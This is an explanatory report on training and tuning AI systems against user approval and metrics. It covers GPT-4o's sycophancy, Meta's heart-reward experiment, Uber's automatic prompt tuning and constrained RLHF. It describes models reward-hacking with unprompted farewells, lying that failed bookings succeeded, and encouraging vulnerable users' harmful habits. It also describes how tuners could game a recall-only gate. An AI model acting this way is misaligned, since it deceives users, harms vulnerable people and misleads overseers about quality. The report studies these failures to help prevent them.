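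OpenAI has applied a blocking check to a different risk. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before broader use inside the company. OpenAI introduced these tests after the attack on Hugging Face. For chat, the card reports better results than the previous model on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI also works on sycophancy between major releases. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a research lead at the company as saying that a new version, shipped four weeks after the first, had improved on sycophancy. So OpenAI clearly measures sycophancy, but it is less clear whether a bad result would by itself stop a launch.

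The rollback did not fully remove sycophancy from GPT-4o. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had meant to retire it the previous August. Silberling calls the model popular and notes that it was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. This shows why user approval alone is a poor guide, though it does not settle whether GPT-4o did more good than harm.

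### Meta's model of a heart

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An extra ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is weak evidence that earning more hearts would keep people coming back, because people who already enjoy the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

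Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had one. Each example included up to ten turns of the conversation, and the model, which they call P[Love], learned to estimate the chance that the last reply would receive a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was bad at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because people rarely give them hearts.

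The researchers then checked whether P[Love] could predict live results. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, and averaged the P[Love] scores of each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in past A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make P[Love] a useful offline test.

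### Three rewards and three weights

The new reward was used alongside two existing ones, one that predicted which replies expert annotators would find more helpful and one that penalised unsafe replies. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling four candidate replies and applying a KL penalty. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

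The other two weights lost influence even though they were kept fixed. At the highest setting the weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness accounts for 54% of the total instead of 70%. OpenAI suspects the same kind of dilution in GPT-4o.

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test. The table combines those results with the offline scores and shows the weight on P[Love] in its first row.

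| Measure | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

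The 28% increase is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The drops in helpfulness scores are harder to interpret. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, so only differences between its scores have a clear meaning. Unless Meta rescaled the scores, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means about 52%. The share of unsafe replies rose by a little over one percentage point in both new versions, although the paper's introduction says that training maintained safety.

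### "Bye! Sending love!"

The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation a user typed gibberish several times, and the model answered each message with another farewell. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, probably in response to the whole conversation, but training rewarded the farewell itself.

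Meta may have made this easier by using a separate set of prompts for each reward. The helpfulness reward applied to instructions and reasoning questions, while P[Love] applied to prompts from ordinary use. If no other reward applied to replies to those ordinary prompts, saying goodbye early in them would not have lowered the model's helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only if the reply also scores well on helpfulness, which would make helpfulness a constraint instead of one weighted term in the reward.

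They report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but the milder version also showed some. Its rate of goodbyes rose from 0.72% to 2.0%, more than half of the increase seen at the highest weight. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example from the milder version, the chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

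Farewells explain little of the 28% gain, though. If replies with "bye" still earned twice the usual number of hearts, increasing their share by two percentage points would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment does not show whether a more cheerful companion serves people better.

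Unlike the proxies that Gao and colleagues tested, P[Love] kept tracking what it was built to predict under optimisation. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two new versions, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. However, hearts stopped tracking the quality of the conversation, and a more accurate model of users' reactions would not have fixed this.

### Two release decisions

Meta could measure how much helpfulness fell as hearts increased, and it could count the goodbyes. Han and colleagues judged the version with the 0.1 weight to be a healthy balance. OpenAI had to weigh a tester's impression against positive metrics, and its decision process gave the impression too little weight to affect the outcome.

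The comparison makes Meta look somewhat better than it should. Han and colleagues describe an experiment, and do not say that Meta released the version they preferred. They also set no limit in advance on how much helpfulness or safety they would give up, so they judged the balance after seeing the results. None of their measures would detect sycophancy. The helpfulness score might fall if a model flattered users too much, but annotators can like flattery too.

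They also propose using P[Love] to block any new version that would receive fewer hearts. This check would catch a rude or useless chatbot, but a model like the April version of GPT-4o would have passed, assuming that users gave hearts as readily as they gave good ratings in OpenAI's A/B test. When a model is trained on user approval, an unusually large rise in approval is also a reason to examine it more closely.

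### When only a few users reward manipulation

OpenAI and Meta both judged their models mainly by averages over many users. An experiment from the year before the GPT-4o update had already shown that such averages can hide problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model learned from its highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then talked to the users again.

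In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as drinking or gambling, and rated the model well if it encouraged them to give in. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though developers had already trained the starting model for safety.

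Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic mix of users in the setting about temptations, where most gave good ratings for sound advice and a minority still rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, and profiles in the minority suggested a gullible or dependent person. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward because it gives each group what it rates highly.

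Suppose that such a model harms every user in the 2% and nobody else. The average rate of harmful replies across all users would then rise by only two percentage points. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A standard test set may contain no profiles of this kind, so its score would not change. Williams and colleagues found a similar result on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users looked the same as the original.

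The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the public tests. Meta's separate safety prompts could have a similar weakness, since good behaviour on adversarial requests may not carry over to a chat about someone's marriage. The second remedy was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to dissuade the user in subtler ways, which are harder to detect.

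The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely this is with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and the profiles made the vulnerable users easy to recognise, although the effect persisted when the profiles did not say outright that the person was gullible. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters.

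Real assistants meet some of these conditions. A chatbot with memory may store a lot of information about its user, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. At Meta, one reply in a thousand received a heart, so the minority who used the button heavily may have shaped the reward for everyone.

To find such behaviour, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged replies to the kinds of conversations used in training, because other test conversations may lack the cues that trigger it. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders do not have the training conversations. Reporting results separately for people who are lonely, in distress or heavy users of the product would also help, if the developer can identify them without invading their privacy. An A/B test could then show whether a popular update was making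 things worse for them.

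## Uber's update process: production samples, a fixed benchmark and rollback

OpenAI and Meta used ratings to retrain the weights of their chat models. Uber instead uses software to rewrite the configuration of an agent in its food-photo system, mainly the prompt. The new version goes live only if it passes a test on human-labelled photos. Gupta and Chopra used the router, which determines whether a photo needs enhancement, as their example, but said that Uber tunes every agent in the system this way.

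### From a production photo to a new configuration

Uber began with a golden dataset of photos that varied in region, dish type and image quality. Human labellers judged the photos by written guidelines, which Uber made as objective as it could to limit the influence of personal taste. Engineers then tuned the agent until it met its guardrail metrics on this dataset.

Restaurants keep uploading photos unlike any in the dataset, so Uber also takes regular samples from production and sends them to labellers, who follow the same guidelines. If the guidelines changed, a disagreement between an agent and a labeller might reflect only the new instructions. But labellers may keep missing kinds of fault that the guidelines don't mention.

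If the labellers say that a photo of a cheeseburger was fine but the router had sent it for enhancement, the disagreement goes to the *diagnoser*, an agent that works out which component is at fault and starts the tuning. A step called Reflect filters noise out of the disagreements and searches for systematic errors. It might find that the router mistakes a softly blurred background for a blurry photo. A step called Synthesize uses this finding and the current configuration to write a new one. The system tests the new configuration on the golden dataset. If it passes, the system registers it in a configuration store and the next production run uses it. If it fails, the tuning continues.

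It can be hard to tell which component to change. If an edited photo shows eight chicken wings where the restaurant's photo had six, the router could have kept the original photo from the editor, the editing prompt could have forbidden additions, and the checker should have rejected the result. The diagnoser can change one agent or several. If it changes only the router, the checker will still miss added food in the next edited photo that reaches it.

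Tuning the checker needs particular care because a more lenient checker raises the editing loop's pass rate without improving the edits. Uber's process guards against this by comparing the agents' outputs with human labels, as long as the labelled photos include recent edits.

Reflect's noise filter can also discard useful evidence. A single photo of a dish with invented shrimp among a thousand ordinary photos may look like noise, although it is the failure Uber most wants to prevent. Cursor's agent learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor discarded examples of them from training. To reduce this risk, Uber could have a person regularly review what Reflect filters out.

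The diagnoser also receives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and written comments from Uber's staff and restaurants. Restaurants know what their dishes look like, but they profit from flattering photos, so their approval of a generous-looking portion is weak evidence that the photo is faithful. Before releasing a configuration that responds to this feedback, the system replays the flagged photos, both good and bad.

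Replaying good examples is useful because a new prompt can break cases that used to work without changing the overall score much. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for smaller models. In one case, the model answered one fewer of 49 legal questions correctly with the new prompt, but 17 answers had changed, eight from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Some such changes are random, since one answer in 42 also changed when they reran an unchanged prompt on another task. Still, most wouldn't show in an overall score, so Uber's gate should also list the photos whose outcome changed.

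### What still depends on people

Gupta said that the loop has no human in it, which is true of the steps after the labels arrive. People still decide what the system should aim for.

| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Defining a better photo | Product, design, policy and legal teams |
| Labelling the golden dataset and production samples | Human labellers |
| Flagging good and bad results | Staff and restaurants |
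| Finding the faulty agent and rewriting its configuration | Diagnoser, Reflect and Synthesize |
| Testing and registering the new version | Automatic pipeline |
| Ordering a rollback | Not disclosed |

Other companies divide the work similarly. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes using human labels to improve automatic judges, then using the judges to improve a chat agent's prompt. In *AI Evals for Cross-Functional Teams*, Paranjape and Haridas (2026) write that engineers at the delivery company DoorDash can supply the records and the judges, but experts in each domain have to define quality and apply the definition.

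The supply of labels therefore limits how fast Uber can learn from production. Uber has not disclosed how often it updates its agents. It could run the tuning pipeline every five hours, as often as Cursor releases new versions, but without new labels the extra runs would only produce more configurations fitted to the same data.

### Recall as a guardrail

The router's guardrail metric is *recall*, the share of photos needing work that it sends for enhancement. Uber chose recall because it doesn't want to miss bad photos. It also measures *precision*, the share of photos sent for enhancement that needed it, but Gupta named only recall as the guardrail.

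A router can achieve perfect recall simply by sending every photo for enhancement. If 300 of 1,000 photos need work, that router has 30% precision and exposes all 700 good photos to damage. A more selective router might find 285 of the 300 poor photos and wrongly send 70 good ones, for 95% recall and 80% precision.

If 2% of edits to good photos make them worse and still get past every check, the first router damages 14 good photos and the second damages one or two. Sending everything for enhancement would therefore improve at most 15 more poor photos, while damaging about 13 more good ones and adding the cost of 630 unnecessary edits. The cheeseburger is an example of this error, which a guardrail based only on recall would not count.

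An automatic tuner makes this weakness more serious. Synthesize could meet any recall target by adding an instruction to enhance the photo when in doubt. The new configuration would pass the gate, which would be a small case of reward hacking in Uber's update process.

The gate therefore needs a second limit, preferably on the share of good photos that the router sends for enhancement. Precision is less suitable because it also depends on the share of photos that are poor. In a region where only 100 of 1,000 photos are poor, the selective router would find 95 of them and wrongly send 90 good ones. Its precision would fall from 80% to 51%, even though it would send the same shares of good and poor photos as before.

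The chicken wings example shows the limit of a router that can only enhance or skip a photo. Gupta called this case a recall miss because the router approved the photo. If "approved" means the router left the photo alone, the photo still doesn't match the menu text. But higher recall would only make the photo more likely to reach the editor, which may invent the missing wings. A better router would have a third option, such as asking the restaurant to correct the photo or the description. Chopra noted that a router can have more than two branches, in which case Uber would measure errors for every combination of correct and chosen branch.

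Recall is also harder to measure than the size of the dataset suggests, because only photos that need work count towards it. If 150 of 500 benchmark photos need work, a recall of 95% has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1.8 percentage points. Production samples must also include photos that the router skipped, since these include the ones it missed.

### How a fixed benchmark wears out

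A benchmark becomes less informative each time someone uses it to choose between versions. Suppose it has 500 photos and a configuration's true accuracy is 90%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 points. If the tuner produces 20 configurations that are all equally good and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 1.87 standard errors above the truth on average. It will appear to be 2.5 points better than it is, and the selection will have achieved nothing.

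Real configurations are usually rewrites of one another and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If two configurations were each 90% accurate and their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 18% of the photos. If that figure is only 6%, the best of 20 configurations still looks about 1.4 points better than the average one by chance, which is enough to hide a small decline.

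Uber's gate tests each configuration against a standard instead of picking the best of 20, but the system keeps tuning until one passes, which creates a similar problem. If the gate requires 90% accuracy, a configuration with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 9% chance of passing. After 20 independent attempts with such configurations, there is about an 85% chance that at least one has passed. Correlated errors would lower this figure, but each attempt would still make it more likely that a substandard configuration passes. Retries in the editing loop weaken the checker in the same way.

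Uber has an advantage over many prompt optimisers because Reflect works from newly labelled production photos, while the golden dataset serves as a separate test. The tuner may therefore learn about the golden dataset's photos only through the test results, without ever seeing them.

This separation matters. Mitra and Mahmud ran their optimiser on a legal task with 64 test questions. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser did not see the test questions, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback. If Uber added failed benchmark photos to the tuning samples, its benchmark could quickly become useless.

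### Evidence from automatic prompt optimisers

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides the best evidence on reused tests. In its main experiments, a language model proposed four rewrites of its own instructions at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small, reused set of items. A check on 600 items that the loop never used showed that the final score on the reused set was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

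Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. Only 4% to 39% improved on the current version, depending on the setting. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher is therefore mostly selecting among harmful changes, some of which score well by chance.

Hu and Tang also started from instructions that already worked well, which is closer to Uber's situation. They tested their own loop and GEPA, an optimiser in which a model studies failures before rewriting the prompt, as in Uber's Reflect step. The tasks were sorting questions by type and sorting bank customers' queries. The table gives each method's reported gain in percentage points, then its gain on the 600 unused items.

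| Method and task | 16 reused items | 256 reused items |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, question types | 12.5 reported, −2.2 real | 5.4 reported, 4.3 real |
| Simple loop, bank queries | 14.1 reported, 0.0 real | 3.3 reported, 1.8 real |
| GEPA, question types | 25.0 reported, 1.6 real | 3.0 reported, 0.8 real |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 reported, 4.1 real | 3.7 reported, 1.9 real |

A larger test set removes most of the absolute error. But when little improvement remains to be found, the gain measured on even 256 items can be two to four times the real one. Each figure is an average over a few runs, and the tasks involved only text, so the exact ratios may not apply to Uber.

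Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap between validation and test gains. For the 17 edited prompts that their optimiser returned, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on hidden tests. They allowed at most three rounds of rewriting, which left less opportunity to overfit.

*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) provides some evidence from images too. It compares six optimisers on eight visual tasks, including medical scans and charts. The method with the smallest average gap between validation and test accuracy rewrites prompts around recurring visual patterns instead of isolated errors. Reflect also looks for systematic problems, although the comparison doesn't prove that focusing on recurring patterns caused the smaller gap.

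One proposed remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the old and new versions on the same items and ignores items that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right and by 0.5 whenever only the old one is, and accepts the change if the score reaches 20. Eight wins in a row from the start would be enough. In experiments with small models and one known improvement, 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by the usual rule brought no real benefit, while PACE accepted only the improvement.

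However, Hu and Tang found that the stricter rules they tested in their main study did not produce better final versions. One standard statistical test rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question task. Uber might still prefer a strict rule, since a bad change affects restaurants and customers, but progress would be slower.

A reused test can also block real improvements. If the current configuration won partly by luck, its recorded score is too high, and a better configuration may fail to beat it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in* and found patterns consistent with it, though they did not isolate the cause. Lock-in would affect Uber only if the gate compares each candidate's score with the current version's old score. Rescoring both versions on new photos would avoid the problem.

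### Keeping the test useful

The most direct remedy is fresh labels, which Uber already collects. Uber could test the current and proposed configurations on each new batch of labelled production photos before passing the batch to Reflect. This would give an unbiased estimate of their performance without extra labelling.

The estimate would still be imprecise. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Even with 500 new photos, if two configurations disagree on 6% of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.1 points. A sample of that size would let Uber rule out a serious decline but not confirm a one-point improvement.

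Fresh labels also don't guarantee a better agent. In one small experiment, Hu and Tang drew new test items for every round, and the final version was no better than with reused items. The main benefit of fresh labels is that the team knows how good its agent is.

A hidden second set adds protection if Uber uses it only for configurations that have passed the first gate. The configuration with 88% accuracy might pass the first gate after many attempts, but it would still have only a 9% chance of passing on a second set of the same size. If Uber resumes tuning after a failure on the second set, that set also becomes less reliable as a test, though more slowly than the first.

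Both sets can miss the same problem if they come from the same source. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that still do well on unused examples from the original source but get worse on related but shifted tasks. These prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions. At Uber, a prompt tuned on well-lit restaurant photos might fail on dim phone pictures from a new market. Recent production samples can reveal this problem, and a steadily growing prompt would be an early sign of it.

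Limiting the number of tests is the easiest remedy. With three attempts per batch of labels instead of 20, the chance that a configuration with 88% accuracy passes falls from about 85% to 25%. It also helps to tell the tuner only whether a configuration passed, because an exact score reveals more about the benchmark and a list of failed photos reveals far more.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing a hidden set, or holdout, more safely. The analyst can query the holdout only through the algorithm, which compares a configuration's average score on the tuning data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the tuning score, so the analyst learns little about the holdout beyond the fact that the two scores agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns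 the holdout score with random noise added. The comparison is also noisy, and the algorithm limits how many times it returns a holdout score.

With a threshold of 3 points, Thresholdout would report 93% for a configuration that scores 93% on the tuning photos and 92% on the benchmark. For one that scores 97% and 90%, it would report about 90%, which exposes the overfitting. The method assumes that both sets come from the same population. Uber's tuning photos are more recent than its benchmark, so a gap could also mean that menus have changed. Splitting each new batch at random into tuning and holdout photos would solve this. But the sampling error of a 500-photo benchmark is already more than one point, so the threshold would have to be several points. Thresholdout could then catch serious overfitting but not verify small gains.

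Teams also need a separate test for the score they report. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend fixing the shortlist of candidates when the search ends and evaluating them on separate items. They found that the winner's score on reused items was 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Part of that gap may exist because the winner really is better than the other candidates, since the reference is a weighted average over the whole shortlist. A candidate that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is closer to a plain average than to the best candidate's score.

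### Rollback

Uber monitors the guardrails after release and can quickly restore an earlier configuration. This protects future photos but does not remove bad edits already on menus. To remove them, Uber would have to find every photo the faulty configuration edited and put the originals back. This would be straightforward if the record Uber keeps for each photo includes the configuration's version number.

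The speed of a rollback depends mostly on how long it takes to notice the problem. Software can detect within minutes that the router is sending twice as many photos for enhancement. A fall in recall shows up only after people label new samples, and invented food may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Releasing each configuration to a small share of restaurants first would limit the damage in the meantime.

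If the diagnoser changes several agents at once, restoring only one could create a combination that nobody has tested. It would be safer to register and restore them as a set.

### Conversion and misleading photos

Once a configuration is live, Uber tracks the health of its marketplace. Chopra named one measure, conversion, meaning whether customers add items to their carts and complete their orders. Uber can break conversion down by region, device and type of dish, and tune the system for particular segments. He and Gupta did not report a measured lift in conversion or any other result, so it is unclear how much the edited photos help.

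A misleading photo can raise conversion because customers order before they see the food. The bigger-looking portions that The Decoder reported are an obvious way to attract orders. Suppose 10,000 people see an honest photo and 5% order, while a flattering edit raises this to 5.5%. Suppose also that 2% of orders are refunded with the honest photo and 4% with the edit.

| Photo | Orders | Refunds | Orders without a refund |
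|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Flattering | 550 | 22 | 528 |

With the flattering photo, conversion rises by 10% while refunds more than double. Orders minus refunds still rise, so subtracting refunds would not reveal the problem, and the refund rate needs its own guardrail.

Many refunds have causes unrelated to the photo, such as late delivery, so complaints that a dish was smaller than pictured or lacked something shown in the photo would be more specific evidence. Many disappointed customers never complain, so Uber should also look at ratings and whether people order from the same restaurant again. Chopra said that Uber tracks many other measures, which may include these.

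A fair test would randomly show some customers the original photo and others the edit. Comparing edited dishes with unedited ones would be misleading, because the router selects dishes with poor photos for editing. The test should also count each customer's total orders. If a better photo of one restaurant's noodles only draws orders away from the restaurant next door, that dish's conversion rises but customers order no more overall. Chopra listed avoiding such cannibalisation among Uber's goals.

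Such a test would need about 21,500 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refund rate from 2% to 2.4%. That is feasible for the whole marketplace but difficult for a single type of dish in one city. Checking many segments also produces false alarms and false successes. If an edit has no effect anywhere and Uber checks 20 independent segments at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change. Uber should repeat the test in that segment before tuning the system for it, because otherwise it could be fitting the system to noise.

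Refunds and complaints show that customers were disappointed, but not always whether the photo was to blame. Photos of the delivered meals would be more direct evidence. According to BGR's *Uber Eats Will Use AI To Make Restaurant Food Photos Look Better*, customers can earn money by photographing their Uber Eats food. Labellers could check whether the portions and ingredients in these pictures match the menu photos. People may photograph mainly their more attractive meals, so a random sample of orders would be better. This comparison could also catch misleading original photos from restaurants, which Uber's checker cannot do because it uses the original as the standard.

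## Enforcing safety limits in training and at release

A constraint, meaning a fixed limit on refunds, could have stopped the flattering food photo, but a penalty for refunds would not have, because the extra orders outweighed it. Developers also choose between penalties and constraints when they train a model.

### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a developer can train a model to behave in one of two ways. Option A earns an average reward of 10 and causes 0.5 units of harm, while option B earns 7 and causes 0.1. If the objective subtracts 5 points per unit of harm, A scores 7.5 and B scores 6.5, so training favours A. If the developer instead limits harm to 0.2, only B qualifies.

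A heavier penalty would also favour B. The options tie at a weight of 7.5, and B wins at any higher weight. But the developer has to find that weight, and it changes with the reward. If a new reward model gave A 20 points, the weight would have to exceed 32.5, while the limit of 0.2 would work in both cases. (The product-form reward for photo editors solves a different problem, since it gives no credit for an unchanged photo but sets no limit on damage.)

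With $J_R$ for the average reward, $J_C$ for the average harm and $d$ for the limit, the constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The usual method turns this into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big).$$

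After each update of the model, the multiplier also changes, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\theta) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. If $\lambda$ starts at 5 and $\alpha = 1$, the model first chooses A, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.3 per round. After nine rounds $\lambda$ reaches 7.7 and the model switches to B.

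Fixing the multiplier removes this adjustment. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward from a constrained optimization problem but keeps the multipliers constant, and acknowledges that the result is an ordinary weighted penalty.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to training language models on human preferences. Annotators compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model* on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful replies a positive score and safe ones a negative score, so a limit on cost can be set relative to zero, the boundary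 between the two.

The researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, with fresh replies and labels each time. From the second round, they also attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. On the test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, against 2.45% for the final model. The model's Elo rating for helpfulness, based on human judgments, rose by 364 points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

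These gains don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also added data. A better test compares the changing multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the replies. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the changing multiplier. In the example with options A and B, a developer who knew the right fixed weight could also have got B. The experiment supports adjusting the weight during training, but it tested only two moderate weights, so it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that does as well.

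### Limiting how far a score can rise

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrained the proxy scores themselves. Quality rises with a proxy score up to some value and then falls, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Moskovitz and colleagues call this value the *proxy point* and try to keep the score from rising past it.

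The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human's reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. When the researchers considered both rewards together, the best values differed from those at which the average peaked for each reward alone, so a developer cannot set each limit separately.

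One version of the method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. If a reward overshoots, its multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. A looser version only stops rewarding further increases, so a reward may still drift past its proxy point as the model improves on another.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that their approach improved the evaluation score. However, it requires some access to the true objective during training, because the proxy alone isn't enough to find the "proxy points", the proxy values at which the evaluation score peaks. They reduce the computation needed by searching for these points within a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later re-implemented the method with one learned reward model and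 also needed a "gold" model to find the proxy point.

### What an average limit permits

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to guarantee through reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

A limit on average harm still permits individual harms. In the earlier example, a model that chooses A a quarter of the time and B otherwise causes an average harm of exactly the limit of 0.2. Its average reward is 7.75, compared with 7 for always choosing B. The changing multiplier leads to this mixture because each round with A raises $\lambda$ by 0.3 and three rounds with B together lower it by 0.3. The limit therefore makes A less frequent, although the developer meant to exclude it.

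Dai and colleagues required an average cost of −3 or less in their second and third rounds. This leaves a margin of safety, but the average would still be −3 if 90% of replies had a cost of −4 and the other 10% were harmful, with a cost of +6.

The other weakness is that measured harm is itself a proxy score. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about one reply in seven as safe or harmful. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful and the cost model detects four fifths of them. Training might reduce detected harms from 8% of replies to 1% but leave the undetected 2% unchanged, so measured harm would be 1% and true harm 3%. If training also favoured harmful replies that the cost model misses, true harm could rise while measured harm stayed at the limit. The 2.45% figure is more trustworthy because it comes from people.

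Most later methods change the constraint or how it is solved. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the safety limit. This guards against a sample that happens to look safe, but not against a faulty cost model. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs because an average can hide a few very bad replies. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. LARA, the method introduced in the 2026 Lagrangian paper, leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes.

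*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to multimodal models and keeps its rule for updating the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to harm above the limit and is large enough. In the example, A exceeds the limit by 0.3, so a penalty of more than 10 points per unit of excess harm would favour B. All of these methods depend on the harm measurement.

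### Guardrails on each output

A guardrail that checks every output before anyone uses it can block an individual harm that a limit on average harm would allow. The right response after blocking an output depends on the task. For example, Uber can keep the restaurant's original photo, but a car keeps moving if its commands are blocked.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore combine a monitor with a *recovery policy*, which chooses a safer action when the monitor rejects one. The idea comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as vehicles. Let $\ell(s)$ measure how far a situation $s$ is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The safety value of a starting point $z$ is

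$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

which is the closest the system comes to failure if it does everything possible to stay safe. A negative value means that failure has become unavoidable. The monitor estimates this value for each proposed action and hands control to the recovery policy if no safe way out would remain.

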